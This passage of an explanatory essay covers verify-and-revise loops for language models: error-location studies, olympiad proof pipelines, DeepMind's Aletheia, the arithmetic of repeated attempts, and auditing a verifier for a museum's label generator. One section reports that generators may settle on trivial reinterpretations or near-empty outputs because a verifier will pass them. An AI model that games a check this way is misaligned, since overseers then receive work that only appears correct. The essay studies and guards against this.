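The failures could mean that models can't find their errors or that they can't fix them. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first wrong step in each. GPT-4, the best of five models at finding that step, was right 52.9% of the time. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the errors were.

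To test whether PaLM 2 could correct errors, the researchers told it which step was wrong. The model rewrote that step and redid the rest of the solution. On puzzles about tracking objects as people swap them, this corrected 43.9% of the wrong answers. It also made 6.7% of the right answers wrong, some of which had come from solutions that contained a wrong step.

Whether the loop helps depends on the model's starting accuracy. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model at 50% would rise to 68.6%, while one at 99% would fall to 92.8%. At the same rates, the loop stops improving accuracy when the model starts out right about 87% of the time. The exact point is uncertain because the 6.7% rate at which the loop made correct answers wrong is based on only 3 of 45 answers.

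Rewriting from a randomly chosen step corrected 20.4% of the wrong answers, so nearly half of the benefit came from trying again, and the rest came from knowing where the error was. In simulations, a tool for locating errors had to be right about 60% to 70% of the time before it fixed more answers than it broke on most of the tasks. GPT-4 was less accurate than that. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that later models still struggled to locate the first wrong step in a student's solution, even when they were also given a correct solution.

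### What reasoning models changed

The models in that dispute answered without long reasoning. Newer reasoning models already check their work as they go. But they can also follow much more demanding instructions for a separate check, and each new call gives them more room to think.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used both advantages. They gave the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, without tools or access to the answers. In each run, one model did every job.

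The model first writes a proof and then tries to improve it. Gemini could use at most 32,768 tokens for thinking in one call and nearly always used them all on the first draft, so the second call partly let it finish. A verifier call then checks the proof step by step and writes a report. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in justification, and it must not try to repair either. An optional call removes mistaken complaints from the report. The generator then revises the proof, and the verifier checks it again.

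This design protects correct work. If the generator disagrees with a complaint, the prompt encourages it to explain the step more clearly rather than change the argument. A correct proof with a longer explanation is still correct, so d should be low. The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes all five checks, and gives up if critical errors or major gaps keep appearing.

All three models solved five of the six problems, which Huang and Yang score as about 85.7%. When each model instead chose the best of 32 separate attempts, Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. MathArena, which tests models on new competitions, later ran the pipeline with Gemini on a contest for university students. The pipeline scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone.

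Two of the earlier objections don't apply to these results, since the loop had no access to the correct answers and the first prompt already required rigour. It's still unclear how much computing the procedure used. Huang and Yang ran all of it "some number of times" for each problem, so it may have used far more than the 32 attempts.

The five checks are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a verifier accepted 30% of wrong proofs and its verdicts were independent, only 0.2% of wrong proofs would pass five times. But the NVIDIA team's general model accepted almost a third of the wrong proofs in its test all eight times it checked them. Huang and Yang say that their verifier seldom missed a critical error, but they did not measure how often it did.

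### From competition problems to research

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that applies a similar loop to research problems. In a diagram from Google DeepMind (2026), the verifier sends each solution along one of three routes. A correct solution becomes the output, and one that needs minor fixes goes to a reviser. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, a critically flawed solution goes back to the generator for a new attempt. The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or the attempts reach a preset limit. If they reach the limit, Aletheia can report that it has no solution.

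Letting a system give up on some problems improves the accuracy of the answers it does give. On 30 olympiad-level problems, Aletheia scored 93% overall and 96% on the 29 it answered. It answered fewer than 60% of a set of doctoral-level exercises, and more than 82% of those answers were correct. It did better than Deep Think, the reasoning system it runs on, even when Deep Think used more compute.

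Feng and colleagues made verification a separate step because they had noticed that a model could identify flaws in its final answer that it had missed while writing it. They suggest that the long reasoning behind a wrong answer may make the answer look better supported than it is. If so, a separate step would help for the same reason a fresh context does, though their comparison doesn't isolate this effect from the other differences between the two systems.

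In February 2026, the team tried Aletheia on FirstProof, ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports two runs with different base models. Both runs answered the same six problems and returned nothing for the other four. Experts judged four of the six answers correct in one run and five in the other. All six problems had a correct answer in at least one run, though the experts disagreed about one problem and people had to choose the better answer in each pair.

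A final check can fail, as one did on a proof for Problem 7. After Aletheia had approved its answers, another call to Deep Think marked each as correct, fixable or wrong. It marked this proof as fixable and revised it, but the experts found the proof critically flawed. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) explains that the proof's central error is hard for GPT-5.4 to refute, and that other apparent faults can easily distract an unguided checker.

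Such mistakes do more damage in longer projects. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes Danus, a system in which many agents work in parallel from a shared collection of facts and a separate verifier model reviews each entry. If the verifier accepts a false entry, several agents may build on it before anyone notices.

### Repeated attempts at fooling the verifier

A loop that keeps trying gives the verifier more chances to catch errors, but also more chances to miss one. Suppose the generator can't answer a question and produces a different wrong answer each time. If the verifier accepts wrong answers at rate F, independently each time, the chance that it has accepted one after n attempts is

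1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

| Attempts | F = 0.02 | F = 0.10 | F = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 6% | 27% | 66% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 83% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% | 97% |

A verifier that catches nine errors in ten will probably approve a wrong answer within ten attempts. This is less likely if the generator keeps repeating an error that the verifier recognises.

Stroebl and colleagues measured how many attempts are worth making. They drew 200 programs for each HumanEval task and used the task's own tests as the verifier. A correct accepted program earned 1 point, a wrong accepted program lost a set number of points, and a task with no accepted program scored 0. When the penalty for a wrong program was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty for wrong programs,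 the best limit was zero attempts.

This is because easy tasks leave the loop early. At the rates given earlier for Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that a task is easy falls from 58% to 17% after one rejection, and to 3% after two. The next table shows what each further attempt offers, given these chances.

| Attempt, if all earlier ones failed | Chance of an accepted correct program | Chance of an accepted wrong program | Accuracy if accepted | Worth making if a wrong program costs less than |
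|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56% | 11% | 84% | 5.1 times a correct one's value |
| Second | 26% | 19% | 58% | 1.4 times |
| Third | 15% | 21% | 42% | 0.7 times |

If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the pipeline should stop after one attempt. If the harm and the good are equal, it should stop after two. This simple model has only two levels of difficulty. For some real models, such as those in the Code Llama family, Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of wrong programs rose more slowly, which allowed many more attempts when errors did little harm.

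They also found that weaker models wrote more programs that passed the limited tests but failed more thorough ones. For many of these models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. The wrong programs that passed were also less readable than the correct ones, so a test that misses an error may let through other faults too.

The same risk exists when the verifier is a model, as Aletheia's work on mathematical problems left by Paul Erdős shows. In December 2025, the team ran an earlier version of Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open, and it returned answers to 212. Mathematicians could definitively grade 200 of these answers and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Excluding the 12 ambiguous cases, Aletheia failed to produce a valid answer to about 625 problems, and on 22% of those it had approved a flawed answer.

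Of the 63 technically correct answers, only 13 addressed the question Erdős had meant. The other 50 relied on a different reading, which often made the problem trivial. A loop that runs until the verifier approves may favour such readings, because they make the question easier to answer convincingly. Similarly, the museum's generator could learn from repeated rejections to write labels that contain almost no information.

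The Erdős problems were an extreme case, since none had a listed solution and most attempts were bound to fail. Later versions of Aletheia did better on FirstProof, whose problems all had known solutions. Still, when a pipeline makes many attempts at hard questions, the answers it accepts are likely to be much less accurate than those it accepts in a test on ordinary questions.

### When to stop and when to ask a person

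The museum should set a limit on attempts before it starts, using a calculation like the one for Llama. For labels, the limit is probably one or two rewrites. An answer accepted on a later attempt needs stronger evidence than one accepted on the first, because the earlier rejections suggest that the task is hard. The museum could require several favourable verdicts on a rewritten label, preferably from different verifiers, since one verifier may repeat its mistake.

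When a verdict calls for revision, the pipeline should keep the original label until a separate call has checked the complaint against the entry and confirmed it. This lowers the chance of replacing a correct label with a wrong one. If the same complaint recurs after a revision, either the complaint is mistaken or the generator can't fix the problem. Another round is unlikely to help in either case, so the label should go to a curator.

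The museum can also calculate when a curator's time is worth paying for. Let q be the chance that a label is correct, s the share of wrong labels that the curator would catch and fix, and h the cost of the curator's check. As before, v is the value of a correct label and c the harm done by a wrong one. If the curator leaves correct labels alone, checking a label is better than printing it unread when

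(1 − q)s(v + c) > h

Suppose a correct label is worth £20, a wrong one does £30 of harm, and having the curator read a label costs £5 and catches 80% of errors. The curator should read any label with more than a 12.5% chance of being wrong. With the mediocre verifier from the start of this section, 24% of the accepted labels are wrong, so the curator should read the accepted labels as well as the rejected ones. With a better verifier (T = 0.95 and F = 0.10), 4% of the accepted labels would be wrong, and the museum could print them without the curator reading them.

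The museum must also compare sending a rejected label to the curator with discarding it. The mediocre verifier rejects 26 labels, 14 of which are already correct. At these prices, sending a rejected label to the curator is worth about £10 more on average than discarding it.

The curator should estimate q from checked labels with the same history, such as those accepted at once or those accepted after one rewrite. A single average would hide the difference between these groups, such as the gap between 84% and 58% in the Llama example. If the curator can't read every label above the threshold, they should start with those that have the highest (1 − q)(v + c).

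The Erdős project used people in two stages for a similar reason. Mathematicians who were mostly not specialists in the relevant areas quickly narrowed down the 212 answers, accepting that they might make some mistakes, and a smaller group of experts examined the answers that remained. The team graded about 15 answers for every one that proved meaningfully correct. That can be worthwhile when a correct answer settles an open problem, but at the same ratio, a museum paying £5 a check would spend about £77 on checks for each correct £20 label.

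## Testing a verify step before relying on it

The museum's calculations depend on T, F and the generator's accuracy p, and so far it has had to guess all three. Published rates are a poor substitute for measured ones because F depends heavily on the generator, so an auditor has to measure the rates on the museum's own labels.

### Collecting and labelling real outputs

The auditor draws a random sample from all the labels the generator wrote, including those the verifier would reject. Two curators read each label beside its entry, without seeing the verifier's verdict, and mark it correct or wrong. A third curator settles their disagreements. The verifier then judges the same labels, and the auditor calculates T and F from its verdicts.

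The curators have to judge the whole label, not just a convenient sign that it is right, such as a correct final number. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn planning problems into mathematics and code. For some models, up to 31% of the outputs that reached the right final number still misrepresented the problem, for instance by turning "exactly two" into "at most two". The team had experts label 6,292 real outputs, and added 484 correct examples and 1,266 with planted errors.

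The auditor should also note why the verifier rejected each wrong label. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing code for computer chips. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but identified the fault in only 41%. A rejection for the wrong reason still lowers F, but it doesn't help a generator that has to revise the work.

### How many labels to read

Suppose the curators find 200 wrong labels and the verifier accepts 60 of them. F is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 37%. Whether that is precise enough depends on how accurate the generator is. If 95% of its labels are correct and T is 0.95, between 1.3% and 2.0% of the accepted labels are wrong, and the museum would probably make the same decision at either end of that range. If only 70% are correct, the range is 10% to 14%.

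Comparing two rates takes more data. The number of wrong labels needed in each group is about

7.85 × [F₁(1 − F₁) + F₂(1 − F₂)] / (F₁ − F₂)²

The 7.85 is based on a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the test's power), both conventional choices. The last two columns show how many labels the curators must read to find that many wrong ones.

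| Purpose | Wrong labels needed | Labels to read if 30% are wrong | Labels to read if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate an F of 30% to within about 6 points | 200 | 670 | 4,000 |
| Tell 30% from 50% | 90 per group | 300 per group | 1,800 per group |
| Tell 30% from 40% | 350 per group | 1,170 per group | 7,000 per group |

Auditing a good generator therefore takes many hours. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReaLMistake, a set of 900 model responses that experts marked as correct or wrong. Marking each response took about six minutes. At that speed, 4,000 labels take 400 hours and 7,000 take 700.

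Harder work takes far more time. Pandit and colleagues spent about two and a half hours on each olympiad solution. Only about 42 of their 200 solutions were correct, so GPT-5's T of 86% has an interval of roughly 72% to 93%. The fewer answers there are of one kind, correct or incorrect, the less precise the rate measured on them.

When comparing two verifiers, the museum can reduce the reading by having both judge the same wrong labels. If one accepts 30% of them, the other accepts 40%, and both accept the same 25%, about 150 wrong labels are enough for the comparison.

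It can also have the curators read every rejected label but only a sample of the accepted ones. With T = 0.95 and F = 0.30, the verifier would reject 330 of 4,000 labels and accept 3,670, including 60 wrong ones. A random 500 of the accepted labels would contain about eight wrong ones. The curators would read 830 labels instead of 4,000, but the interval for F would widen to about 18–45%.

A third option is to pick difficult entries. GPT-4 erred on ReaLMistake's tasks more than 60% of the time, so collecting 200 errors would take only about 320 responses. But the verifier may do better or worse on difficult entries than on ordinary ones.

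### Testing for an own-error effect

If model A both writes and checks the labels, the auditor can borrow the design of Jin and colleagues on a smaller scale. Model B writes labels for the same entries, and the auditor collects the wrong ones from both models. Model A then judges them all without knowing who wrote them, and so does model C, which wrote none of them. These figures are invented:

| Verifier | A's wrong labels accepted | B's wrong labels accepted | Difference |
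|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Model C | 35% | 30% | 5 points |

Model C also accepts more of A's errors, so A's errors are probably a little more plausible. The other 15 points are an estimate of the own-error effect. With 200 wrong labels from each writer, this estimate is uncertain by about 13 points either way. It could also be wrong if C resembles one of the writers, so several outside verifiers are better than one. The original six-model test used 122,364 verdicts.

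If the effect is large, the museum should try another verifier. If A accepts errors from every source equally often, stricter or narrower instructions are a better first step.

### Spending the same money without a verifier

A verifier with a good T and F may still not be worth its cost. The auditor should calculate the whole pipeline's cost per label, including retries, and spend the same amount on a stronger generator or longer reasoning with no separate check. Curators then judge the final labels from both arrangements without knowing which produced them, and count any entries left unlabeled. In a similar comparison, Huang and colleagues found that a simple vote among nine answers beat a debate that used nine responses.

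This comparison also needs a large sample. Showing that a pipeline reduces wrong labels from 5% to 3% takes about 1,500 final labels from each arrangement. A smaller test can still rule out a large improvement.

### Questions with known answers

Crowdsourcing companies had a cheaper way to test people. Appen's version uses test questions, which the customer answers in advance and the platform scatters at random through the job. Contributors must do well on a quiz of these questions before they start, and the platform continues to test them while they work. *DeepFact* (2026) tested specialists with PhD-level training in a similar way as they checked claims in research reports written by models. The researchers altered real sentences to imitate failures they had seen in a pilot study, such as a citation to the wrong source, and confirmed each error by hand.

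The museum can test a model verifier in the same way. It seeds an error by changing "around 1680" to "in 1911" in a label that a curator has approved, then sends the label to the verifier among the day's ordinary ones. Seeding 200 errors takes 200 small edits, while finding 200 natural errors would take 4,000 readings. The museum should also include approved labels that it hasn't changed, because a verifier that rejects everything would catch every seeded error. The pipeline must remove the altered labels before printing.

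Seeded errors are especially useful for detecting a drop in the verifier's performance. If it usually catches 90% of them but catches only 70% one week, something has changed, perhaps because the provider has updated the model.

### Do seeded errors predict natural ones?

Mahmud's chip designs allow a close comparison of natural and seeded bugs. For 42 designs, the benchmark had both a natural bug, which a model made while writing the design, and a seeded one, which a program inserted by changing a single operation. The 12 reviewers missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 verdicts (5.6%) and the seeded bug in 9 of 504 (1.8%). Estimating F from the seeded bugs alone would have given about a third of its real value. Ten of the 12 reviewers missed more natural bugs than seeded ones, but all the verdicts concern the same 42 designs, so the evidence is weaker than the number of verdicts suggests.

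Mahmud suggests that a single changed operation stands out, while a model's own bug sits in code the model generated to look right. Seeded errors may also be too much like textbook mistakes. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84% of model-written student programs for real ones and rated their errors as more plausible than real students' errors. But the simulated errors were mostly textbook slips, while 28% of the real ones fitted none of the main categories. A seeded error that looks realistic to a curator may therefore still differ from the errors the generator makes.

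Other comparisons show larger gaps, but their seeded and natural errors also differed in other ways. Tsui's models recovered from most seeded maths errors but few of their own, and their own errors came from harder problems. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five models as code reviewers. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score of 0.847 on seeded bugs and 0.066 on real code changes. However, the real changes had a median of 117 lines, compared with 5 for the seeded ones. The labels for the real bugs also came automatically from the lines each fix changed, including unrelated tidying.

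Even when seeded errors misestimate how many real errors a verifier catches, they may still rank verifiers usefully. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that models whose software tests caught more seeded bugs also tended to catch more real ones. The ranking isn't always reliable. In Kumar and colleagues' test, Haiku came first on both kinds of bug, but Minimax M2.7 came second on seeded bugs and last on real ones.

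Seeded errors can also expose a particular weakness that an overall score would not reveal. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes an automatic grader that caught 91% of seeded errors in simulated medical work but missed all 38 in which the agent skipped a laboratory check. A rule-based checker then examined 587 unaltered runs that the grader had accepted and found nine in which the agent had not retrieved a laboratory result it needed.

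For simple tasks, a designer can measure how closely the seeded errors match natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) took 100 multiplication errors that a model had made and generated 10,000 artificial errors at the same point in each calculation. Nearly all of the model's errors appeared among the artificial ones. A museum label can go wrong in too many ways for seeded errors to match natural ones exactly, but the museum can base its seeded errors on the kinds of mistake its curators have found. It should still use natural errors to estimate F.

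### What benchmarks of natural errors show

ReaLMistake was an early attempt to test verifiers entirely on errors made by models. A January 2024 version of GPT-4 caught 60% of an earlier GPT-4's faulty responses when the task was writing maths problems, but only 12% to 13% on two tasks about facts. Experts caught 82% to 96%. The share GPT-4 missed, F, was therefore about 40% on the first task and 87% to 88% on the others.

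Newer models do much better, though not on everything. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts label 888 university-level proofs written by models.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted (T) | Invalid proofs accepted (F) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% |

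These rates are probably worse than they would be on ordinary proofs, because the researchers kept proofs on which another model's repeated verdicts had disagreed. The chip reviewers made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct designs. Eleven of the 12 accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but GPT-4.1 rejected 59% of the correct ones. A museum that chose a verifier based on either benchmark could prepare for the wrong type of error.

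### Labels, repeat runs and tuning

**A related model marks the labels.** Suppose the verifier accepts 60 of 200 wrong labels, but the museum uses a related model instead of curators to mark the labels. If that model misses 40 of the same 60 errors, and 10 of the 140 that the verifier caught, the museum will count 20 acceptances among 150 wrong labels and report an F of 13% when the real figure is 30%. A model is safer when it only has to compare a verdict with an expert's answer. The model that Kong and colleagues used for this agreed with people 96.7% of the time.

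Human-made answers need checking too. Experts who audited six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) traced 63% of the error cases they examined to faults in the benchmarks. In Mahmud's original set of 120 designs, six supposedly faulty designs turned out to work, and they accounted for half of the bugs that reviewers had apparently missed.

A single run can mislead because a verifier can give different verdicts on the same label. Song found that the fresh session's F1 score fell from 37.2% in the first run to 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but it doesn't replace a larger sample. Three runs on 200 wrong labels still test the verifier on only 200 errors, and effectively fewer if the generator keeps making the same one.

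**Choosing a prompt by its test score makes that score look better than it should.** If the museum tries ten prompts that all have a true F of 30%, the best will score about 25% on 200 wrong labels by luck, assuming their verdicts are independent. Trying many prompts is tempting because wording matters. On ReaLMistake, asking models to "detect errors" instead of asking whether a response was valid raised the share of errors they caught by 17 percentage points on average, though strong models changed little.

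The remedy is to tune the prompt on one set of labels and test the final version once on another. When labels are scarce, the museum can divide them into five parts, choose the prompt using four and test it on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been used for testing. Mahmud did this when choosing panels of three reviewers. The best panel picked in hindsight was right 98.2% of the time, while panels picked without seeing the test designs were right 97.4% of the time, no better than the best single model.

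### When a model changes

If the museum replaces the verifier, it needs to test the new one on the same labelled outputs, even if the new model has a similar overall score. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three leading models shared on average only 16% of their errors on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. A new prompt or output format also calls for a retest. Asking GPT-4.1 to trace the design and give its reasons before its verdict, instead of after, raised its accuracy on the chip designs from 70% to 86%.

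A new generator requires new outputs and new human judgments of them, but the museum can begin with a small sample. A few dozen wrong labels are enough to reveal a jump in F as large as the one Zhou and colleagues saw (from 32% to 83%), though not a rise from 30% to 40%.

### A checklist for the auditor

1. Sample the generator's real outputs before any filtering.
2. Have people label them without seeing the verifier's verdicts, and recheck some of the labels.
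3. Report T and F separately, with intervals and the number of wrong outputs.
4. Test the verifier on other models' errors if it checks its own work.
5. Compare the final results with the same money spent on no verifier.
6. Run the test several times, on labels that nobody used to tune the prompt.
7. Keep sending seeded errors and known-correct outputs through the live pipeline.
8. Retest after any change to the generator, the verifier or its prompt.
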